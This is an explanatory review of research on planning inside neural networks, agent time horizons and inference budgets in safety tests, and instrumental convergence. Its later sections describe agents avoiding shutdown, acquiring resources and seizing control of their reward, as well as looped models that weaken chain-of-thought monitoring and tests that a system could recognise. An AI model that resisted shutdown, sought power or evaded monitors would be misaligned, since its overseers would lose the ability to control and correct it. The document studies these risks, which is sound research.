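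Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, scoring their outcomes and choosing the best. They tentatively concluded that the network doesn't do this, because they found no activations that represented a plan's value. The later study found that conflicting paths suppress each other until the stronger one wins, which lets the network choose between plans without scoring each one separately.

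Extra time also had limits. When the researchers adapted the network to larger boards, it solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16 and above, however much time it had. In the follow-up study, multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a level 40 squares wide. This suggests the limit came from how well the network could hold a long path together.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

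The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studies the network without the search, so that it picks each move in a single pass. Developers had trained the network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version, so learning some of what search does would have helped it in training.

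In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should matter before anyone has moved. The researchers tested this by running the network on a slightly altered position and copying the activations for one square into its run on the original.

Across the puzzles, doing this to the landing square of the player's second move (the rook's square in the example) reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential of the other squares had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe also identified the second move 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained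 network.

The puzzles were unusual positions because Jenner and colleagues kept only the 22,500, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. Their results therefore show that the network can look ahead, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. They also followed only one line of moves in each position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that this look-ahead behavior varies greatly between positions.

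A network can also look ahead correctly and still output a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would have played after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the move read off at a middle layer was the winning one, but the final output was different. These puzzles still showed evidence of look-ahead, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the correct move than for the move it output.

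The correct moves were often sacrifices, and the final layers tended to replace them with quieter moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from this preference for safe play, the network solved 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Learned habits can therefore override a planning mechanism, so finding one is not enough to predict what a system will do. Tests of a system's outputs can also underestimate what it can work out.

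### Choosing words in advance

Language models write one token at a time, but writing a good rhyme requires some planning. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, the model had activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The planned ending had therefore also shaped the words before it.

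In a sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a planned word of their own, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found signs of planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

Hanna and Ameisen call this planning only if it meets two conditions. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write the word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also make the model choose earlier words that fit, which they call backward planning. Their simplest test used a sentence beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of the more common "a", a model must already represent "accountant".

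Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Suppressing the largest model's representation of the coming noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening that representation in the mid-sized models corrected many of their mistakes, so these models had the beginnings of the same mechanism.

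Couplets gave much weaker evidence of planning. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, they produced it up to about 40% of the time. But the new words leading up to the rhyme made it no more likely than the original words did. The models planned forward but showed little sign of planning backward, and even the largest rarely planned several tokens ahead.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed the activations at a single token near the end of the first line, which in one case changed the second line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then took second lines that the models had written normally, removed the last word and hid the first line. Every model still completed these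 lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading towards it.

The two studies used different tests, which may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which might produce a rhyme after almost any line. Maar and colleagues removed every other clue to the rhyme, so their test could detect a weaker effect.

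A model might also rhyme by looking back at the first line when it needs to, without storing a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion, relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Probes could find information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but the models did not depend on it there. A researcher using only probes would have mistaken this information for a plan.

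### How far the plans reach

In these experiments, no plan extended beyond the task. The Sokoban network planned up to the end of a level, the chess network a few moves into a puzzle, and the language models to the end of a phrase or line. These findings concern planning depth and provide no evidence of a long goal horizon. In Sokoban, the researchers could read where the agent would push a box, but they already knew its objective because they had chosen the reward.

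Taufeeque and colleagues began their work partly because they worried that a network might learn to plan towards a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. Finding such a goal would be harder than finding a planned rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a hidden goal may never produce one revealing word, so researchers would have to trace the causes of broader actions, such as making a particular suggestion, which few have tried to do.

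Training may also affect how much models plan. While a language model learns to predict text, it always sees the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an", so the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own choices, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may put more pressure on it to plan. Larger Qwen3 models also planned more than smaller ones in their study, so small models are a poor guide to how far ahead the largest ones plan.

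### More loops and no more text

Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. To spend longer on a problem, an ordinary transformer has to write more tokens, which leaves text that someone can read. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, instead sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. If f is the calculation that those layers perform and h₀ is what enters them, then

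h₁ = f(h₀), h₂ = f(h₁), and so on up to hᵣ after r loops

Each loop adds computation without adding text. A shared block with 1 billion parameters needs about 2 billion operations per token for each loop, so 50 loops take about 100 billion. That is as much as one pass through an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters, although the block has only a fiftieth as many weights.

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces looped models to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues applied the idea to a larger language model, Huginn-3.5B, trained on 800 billion tokens. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), Huginn did better on reasoning tests when it used up to 50 loops, with an effective compute budget like that of a 50-billion-parameter model. It learned this without examples of written reasoning,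 and it can work with a smaller context window because it doesn't have to store a long chain of thought there.

Loops must run one after another, so 50 loops take about 50 times as long as one. In standard designs, the model also stores a separate set of intermediate results for every loop, which can use too much memory for a phone or laptop. More loops don't reliably produce better answers, a problem that *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics* aims to fix.

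Like these models, the smaller Sokoban network reuses its layers and benefits from extra passes. But a better score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a looped language model is predicting future outcomes, because the model could be using the loops to do arithmetic or recall facts. To find out, researchers would need to probe the activations after each loop and then change them, as they did with the Sokoban network.

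Looped models would also make two common safeguards less effective. An overseer who reads the chain of thought would have less to read, which is already happening as ordinary frontier models get better at solving problems without visible reasoning. A cap on tokens would no longer cap computation, because a model limited to 1,000 tokens could run either one loop or fifty loops per token.

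## Budgets, task length and safety tests

Testers can measure an agent's task horizon without looking inside its network by giving it tasks of known length and counting how many it finishes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, developed the usual method, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) describe. They first timed experts on three collections of tasks, including 66 short new ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, so times of 1 and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. The mean excludes people who gave up, answered wrongly or ran out of time after eight hours, which probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are.

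Each model then attempts each task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. Task length is the time a human would take, so an agent with a 4-hour horizon might finish a 4-hour task in ten minutes.

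The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, doubling about every seven months. As models improved, METR needed longer tasks, so its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest measurements. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

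The new tests also include work that a computer can't check, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that depends on judgement.

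### Why long tasks fail

In 2025, Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose that for every minute of work a person would need, the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Statisticians call this a constant hazard. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. It completes half the tasks of length h, a quarter of those of length 2h, and in general

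success rate = 2^(−t/h)

One possible cause is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task.

With a half-life of 4 hours, about 16% of the surviving runs fail in each hour's worth of work. To find the 80% horizon, set 2^(−t/4) equal to 0.8. This gives t = 4 × log₂(1/0.8) = 4 × 0.32, or about 1.3 hours. Higher standards shorten the horizon dramatically:

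| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 80% | 1.3 hours |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes |

Checking and retrying can change these numbers a lot. Suppose the agent can recognise a failed result perfectly and may attempt the whole task up to three times. Its 80% horizon rises from 1.3 hours to about 5. It does better still if it checks after each hour of work and can redo a failed hour once. An hour of work then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 2.5% of the time. The half-life rises from 4 hours to 27, and the 80% horizon to almost 9 hours. The retries add about 16% more work, not counting the checks.

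Check quality matters as much here as within a chain of thought. If the agent detects only half its mistakes, hourly checks raise the half-life to about 7 hours instead of 27.

### Evidence against a constant hazard

METR's estimates for recent models don't fit a single half-life. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard would put the second figure at 44 minutes. The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours at 50% and just over 1 hour at 80%, whereas a constant hazard would put the 80% figure at 4 hours 40 minutes.

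These agents fail more often on short tasks and less often on long ones than the half-life model predicts. The difference is large for tasks well beyond the horizon, which may include the most dangerous ones. An agent with a constant hazard succeeds 0.1% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. Fitting METR's formula to GPT-5's two figures and extending it that far gives about 13%.

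This evidence is indirect, because METR estimates both horizons from a curve whose general shape it chose in advance. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Under a constant hazard rate, a 30-minute task would carry 15 times the total hazard of a 2-minute one. Fithian concludes that raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

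The hazard could still be constant within each task. If an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and 1 hour on the rest, its 50% horizon across all of them is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon is about 40 minutes. A single half-life of 3 hours would put the 80% horizon at 58 minutes. Averaging over easy and hard problems similarly produced the power laws in repeated sampling. So the evidence counts against one half-life for all tasks, but it doesn't rule out Ord's mechanism for a particular task.

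### What larger budgets reveal

The measured horizon also depends on when the tester stops the run. METR gave models a generous token limit, but many tests allow only a modest number of tokens or steps. A low limit used to make little difference, because models often lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, found that recent models, unlike earlier ones, made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the normal size. Success rates on AISI's tasks rose in the familiar logarithmic pattern. The models solved about 8% of these tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the main expense is repeating many tasks several times.

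AISI's researchers then tested whether the same was true in other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared three generations of models from each of two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. They used five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, 86 tasks to carry out through a computer's command line
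- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 real software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, 12 expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert questions from many fields
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria

They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 short hacking challenges and for five models on The Last Ones, a long, 32-step simulated cyberattack.

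Every model on the five main benchmarks ran in the same simple agent program. When a run exceeded 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier text with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. In one condition, the program confirmed only that it had saved the answer; in the other, it reported whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, its score. Each model ran five times on each task in each condition, and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right.

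The table shows average gains in percentage points. The last column compares one run with ten shorter runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting | Gain from ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
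| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

A larger budget made little difference to results on the two software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets are already large. It improved results much more on FrontierMath, though that figure comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

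On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. A model can't find out through more reasoning alone whether its medical advice would satisfy a doctor. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the necessary knowledge, or that the automated grader may limit the scores.

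HealthBench's other two gains don't contradict this, because for those comparisons the researchers turned its scores into passes and fails and counted the best answer from each run or set of runs. A user would need some way to recognise the best answer. When the researchers counted only a run's first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

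Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Without feedback, over 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer, rather than because it ran out of tokens. The model tends to make the same mistake again, so its retries are less useful than the independent attempts in the half-life calculation.

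### How newer models use the compute

McFadyen and colleagues also examined why newer models scored higher. They counted a task as solvable by a model if at least two separate runs solved it. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks analysed, and solved those tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. The newer models used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. They gained less from splitting a budget among ten runs, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did better with one long run.

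In July 2026, AISI converted its curves for cyber tasks into 80% horizons. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens took one recent model from 40 minutes to 4 hours, compared with the rise from about 2 hours to 14 for the best models. (METR's headline figures use 50% success and different tasks, so the two sets of horizons aren't comparable.)

Older models gained less from the same increase in token budget, so the budget also affects how fast the field seems to be progressing. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

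AISI also measured how many more tokens long tasks need. It took the cheapest successful run for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the token count followed a power law in human time:

tokens = c × t^a

where c is a constant and a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, doubling a task's length doubles the tokens it needs, and if a is 0.7, it raises them by about 60%. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

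The formula is too rough for choosing a budget. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task, which rise much faster than the formula does. Even if a is 1, a 40-hour task should need only 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or millions instead of billions. The figures would fit better if the exponent applied to tokens instead of human time. A tester planning for week-long tasks could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, depending on whether the formula or the figures are right.

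Researchers also disagree about how newer models improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agrees that the largest useful budget has grown over time but finds no consistent trend in how much models gain per token. In AISI's results, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, which the averages don't show.

### What a low score means

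Suppose a tester stops a run at 10 million tokens, but it would have succeeded after 12 million. The run counts as a failure, which a larger budget could turn into a success. Raising the budget can't undo earlier successes as long as the tester counts any correct answer, so a score at a fixed budget is a lower bound on what the model can do with more.

This bound applies to a model's ability to do something dangerous, but not to how often it misbehaves. Longer reasoning made some models easier to control and others harder, so a model that behaves well at a small budget may behave better or worse at a larger one. The bound is loose even for ability, because McFadyen and colleagues used one basic agent program and a determined attacker could build a better one.

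In an illustration from AISI, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A company or government that treats a 20% success rate as the danger level would judge the model safe at the first budget and dangerous at the second.

Testers can tell that a score is probably too low if the curve is still rising where they stop. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the last doubling of the budget:

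slope at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40% at 5 million tokens and 43% at 10 million, it is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat any gain under 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau, which is a strict standard for such small samples. With 100 tasks run five times each, two extra successes in the last doubling count as continued improvement. On FrontierMath, where five runs make 60 attempts, one extra success is enough. Some of the plateaus and rises could therefore be due to chance.

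### Whose budget should the test match?

Noam Brown argues that current safety tests use budgets far below those of the most dangerous attackers. In *RL for LLMs*, Brown (2026) told students at Stanford that tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological, chemical and nuclear weapons usually cost less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million, or 100,000 times as much.

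At AISI's average price, $10 million would buy a million runs of up to 50 million tokens each. If an attack works once in a million independent tries, that budget would give an attacker better than even odds of at least one break-in. That success rate is far too low for any affordable test to detect. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* adds that attackers can adapt by generating many versions of a request or using other models to improve an attack, so the extra money buys more than repetitions of the original test.

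Brown proposes that developers report performance as a curve over compute and update benchmarks and safety frameworks to account for realistic heavy use. If nobody can afford to test at an attacker's budget, Brown says developers should project the results at that budget. Brown also thinks expensive tests would give early warning, because something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year.

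That example assumes a very fast fall in prices. At Ord's estimate of a factor of 4 a year, the same fall would take six to seven years. Even the slower rate matters for a test, because people keep using a model after its release. At that rate, an attacker who spends $1,000 in two years will get what $16,000 buys today, so a test at today's prices should allow for $16,000 of spending.

AISI and Irregular suggest a different way to choose a budget. They divide the total cost of all runs by the number of successes. This cost per success is high when the budget is too small to finish anything, falls as more runs succeed, and rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Suppose 2% of runs succeed with a $2 cap, 20% with a $10 cap and 30% with a $60 cap. If each run uses its full allowance, a success costs $100 at the $2 cap, $50 at the $10 cap and $200 at the $60 cap.

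The $10 cap is the best guide to what a criminal trying to make money would do. But it misses a third of the successes possible at $60, a price a government may care little about. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both ends of the curve, to show what almost anyone could do with a small budget and what a well-funded group could do with a large one.

### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

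In early 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, the Gemini 3 mode for harder reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Google published no safety results with it, and critics complained. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google replied that the added capability did not trigger the testing requirements in its own safety framework, but that it had run extra tests and would share them.

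Brown replied that the critics were missing the point, because anyone willing to build a program around an existing model and spend more on it could already get well beyond Deep Think's capabilities. He argued that the developers should have measured what Gemini 3 Pro could do with, say, $1,000 of compute when they first released it. If they had, turning on Deep Think would have changed little except convenience.

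*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks* accepts part of this argument. If outsiders could already match Google's method, Google should have used that method when testing the original model; otherwise, the new mode needed its own tests. But much of the difficulty of using a large budget is working out how to spend it. A product that automatically spends $1,000 of compute to improve an answer gives that ability to people who couldn't have built such a system themselves.

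The case was also less clear than either side first thought. The new Deep Think ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its higher scores came partly from the model and not just from extra compute.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model stayed below Google's critical level for cyberattacks, both with and without Deep Think. Once the testers allowed for cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even heavy use of Deep Think did not suggest a higher cyber capability.

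AISI, which found large gains from extra tokens on cyber tasks, let an agent keep working, while Google turned on a particular reasoning mode. An agent that can try an exploit, see it fail and try another may gain more than one that thinks harder before each step. The model card gives neither budgets nor scores for its cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell whether this explains the different results. A published curve of scores against budgets would have been more useful for this than the statement that the model remained below the critical level.

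### Projecting from cheaper runs

Testers can estimate the score at every budget up to the cap without separate runs for each, by recording how many tokens each long run had used when it first succeeded. To estimate scores beyond the cap, they can fit a straight line to the scores on a logarithmic scale and extend it.

A test with a small token budget is least informative when a task is just beyond what that budget allows. In AISI's illustration, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 18 points per tenfold increase. Extending that line gives 48% at 500 million tokens. The same line suggests that a tester who stopped at 500,000 would have seen no successes, and so would have had no slope to extend.

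Giving credit for partial progress can help. On The Last Ones, a model that completes 12 of the 32 steps still gets a partial score. But using that score to judge how close the model is to finishing assumes that the remaining steps are about as hard as the earlier ones, and a single step the model can't do will stop it however large the budget.

The line can also be wrong at high budgets. A model's score may level off long before it reaches 100%, as on HealthBench. AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. Learned reasoning may stop helping beyond the lengths used in training (the question of compute extrapolation). A slope measured on an old model may be too low for a new one, and an attacker who adds a reliable way to check answers may get a steeper curve from the same model.

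All these errors grow as a projection extends further beyond the tested budget. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is a 20-fold increase, while going from $100 to $10 million is 100,000-fold. AISI lists prediction from cheaper runs as an open problem and is developing methods for it. It is also trying to define a minimum informative budget by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. Until the prediction methods have proved accurate against actual runs, it is safer to use a projection to justify a more expensive test than to justify skipping one.

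### Runs that last for months

More money can't shorten a test that depends on elapsed time. Brown imagines agents that work on one task for months, and points out that the only sure way to learn what they do after a month is to run them for a month. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take a month.

New models arrive quickly by comparison. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 three months after GPT-5.2. If a month-long test finds a problem, the developer has to fix it and repeat the test, and by the end of the second test the next model may be a month away. With three-month runs, the first test might not finish before the next model is ready. The developer would then have to delay the release or release the model without testing its longest runs.

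Many short runs can replace a long one only if the risk is the same every day. In that case, 300 one-day runs without a harmful act would be good evidence that the daily chance of one is below 1%. A 1% daily chance would still mean a 26% chance of at least one harmful act over 30 days.

The short runs would miss any problem that takes time to develop. An agent that keeps replacing its earlier work with summaries, as in the AISI experiments, may lose an instruction it received on the first day. Starting a test from a saved copy of a long run would help find such problems, but someone has to complete the long run first. A developer could also cap customers' runs at the longest duration it has tested, and raise the cap as longer tests finish.

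## Longer horizons and unwanted actions

An agent with a long job can gain by preparing. It might ask for passwords it will need later, reserve extra computing power, or make sure nobody stops it halfway. Philosophers call such steps instrumental because they serve some further goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012, holds that a few of these steps would help an agent with almost any goal. The usual examples are acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But preparation takes time and resources, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much of the future counts toward the agent's objective.

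### When preparation pays

Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now for a tool that earns it 0.1 points at every later step. If its objective counts the next H steps equally, the tool adds 0.1 × H points in total, so getting it is worthwhile only if H is more than 10.

Other objectives never stop counting but give later steps less weight. With a discount factor γ, as in MuZero, the tool returns

0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ)

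This is more than 1 only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91. With γ = 0.9, the tool returns 0.9 points, so the agent loses by buying it. With MuZero's γ of 0.997, it returns about 33 points.

The same arithmetic applies to avoiding shutdown. If an agent earns 0.1 points for each step it runs and loses 1 point for stopping someone from switching it off, it gains from preventing shutdown only if its objective counts rewards over more than ten further steps. A developer could remove the incentive by shortening the goal horizon or by making the penalty larger than the total reward the agent would earn by staying on.

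More test-time compute doesn't change γ, but it can let the agent look further ahead. The table shows the return an agent would predict if it counted only the steps it had simulated.

| Steps simulated | Predicted return, γ = 0.9 | Predicted return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 6.28 |

With γ = 0.99, an agent that looks ten steps ahead turns the tool down, and one that looks eleven steps ahead buys it. The objective favoured the purchase all along, but the agent had to plan far enough to find that out. With γ = 0.9, no amount of planning makes the tool worth buying. (A planner that also estimates the value of later positions, as AlphaZero does, could see the benefit without simulating so many steps.)

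A larger budget can also let the agent take more steps before its task ends. The agent loses points by buying the tool if it has only eight steps left, but gains 4 points if it has fifty, even though its objective still gives no weight to anything after the task. An agent that acts once a second takes 3,600 steps in an hour, so even an objective that ends this afternoon can favour a lot of preparation.

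### The power-seeking theorems

The toy case uses one objective, chosen in advance. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied what happens across a wide range of objectives. They used a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, some actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

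They defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The first factor keeps the result on the same scale as the rewards. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent either stay put or settle in one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Power in this sense means having options, not necessarily control over people.

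To define "most" objectives, the researchers took a reward function and considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. In their main example, an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down. It could stay for ever in any of four states: shutdown, one in the left room and two in the right. If all the rewards differ and the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, shutting down can be its best choice only if shutdown has the highest reward of those four states, which happens in a quarter of the shuffles.

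Turner and colleagues had proved only that at least half of the shuffles favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised that to at least three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They also suggested that perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

The agent's horizon greatly affects how often it chooses shutdown. An agent that values only the next step compares just three states, so it chooses shutdown in a third of the shuffles. If the rooms contained a thousand places to stay, that agent would still choose shutdown a third of the time, while one that maximised its long-run average would choose it at most about once in a thousand shuffles.

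Turner and colleagues proved two main results. The first, which holds for every discount factor, is that an action tends to be optimal if the options it leads to include a copy of the options that the alternative leads to. This result requires exact symmetries that few environments have. The second result, about shutdown, covers many more environments, but they proved it only for agents that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1.

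Both results assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite environment it can fully observe. Real systems don't meet these conditions, though more search can bring them closer to optimal behaviour when their world model is accurate. The researchers only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

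In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this gap is too wide for the theorems to support fears of catastrophe. An agent could keep its options open to help people. Money is useful for most goals, but that doesn't mean most people would rob a bank if they could get away with it. They also value other people's welfare and the law. Thorstad also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

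Thorstad mainly objects to the shuffling. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't avoid the opposite values just by luck, and giving that person more crimes to choose from would not make them more likely to commit one. Training doesn't assign values at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

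Thorstad also invents a case called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see no real difference between Dreamland and shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

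This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the toy case. An agent that earns points only by doing its job would gain nothing from Dreamland, however large it was. The danger therefore depends on which objectives training produces, and the theorems don't address that.

### Long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system whose goal is to maximise its reward, where people decide when to give the reward and sometimes withhold it. If the system is capable enough and plans far enough ahead, it can get more reward by taking control of the reward away from people.

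Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, set out the assumptions in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must also be unable to rule out that it could get high reward by interfering with the process that delivers it. Testing that possibility must not have too great a downside, and taking control must be possible. Once such an agent had set its reward to the maximum, it could still improve its prospects by making interruption less likely. The probability of interruption never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a use for more energy.

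Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen accepts that some of these agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but says nobody knows how to build them reliably. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, Cohen's research centre, explains why testing is also difficult. Testers would have to find out whether a system would escape human control without giving it the chance to do so. They could offer a fake chance, but this would stop working once a system could recognise the test. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose forbidding developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents.

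Critics object that an agent trained with rewards need not pursue reward. A chess program, for example, might simply try to win. People learn partly from the brain's reward signals, yet most don't spend their lives trying to maximise those signals.

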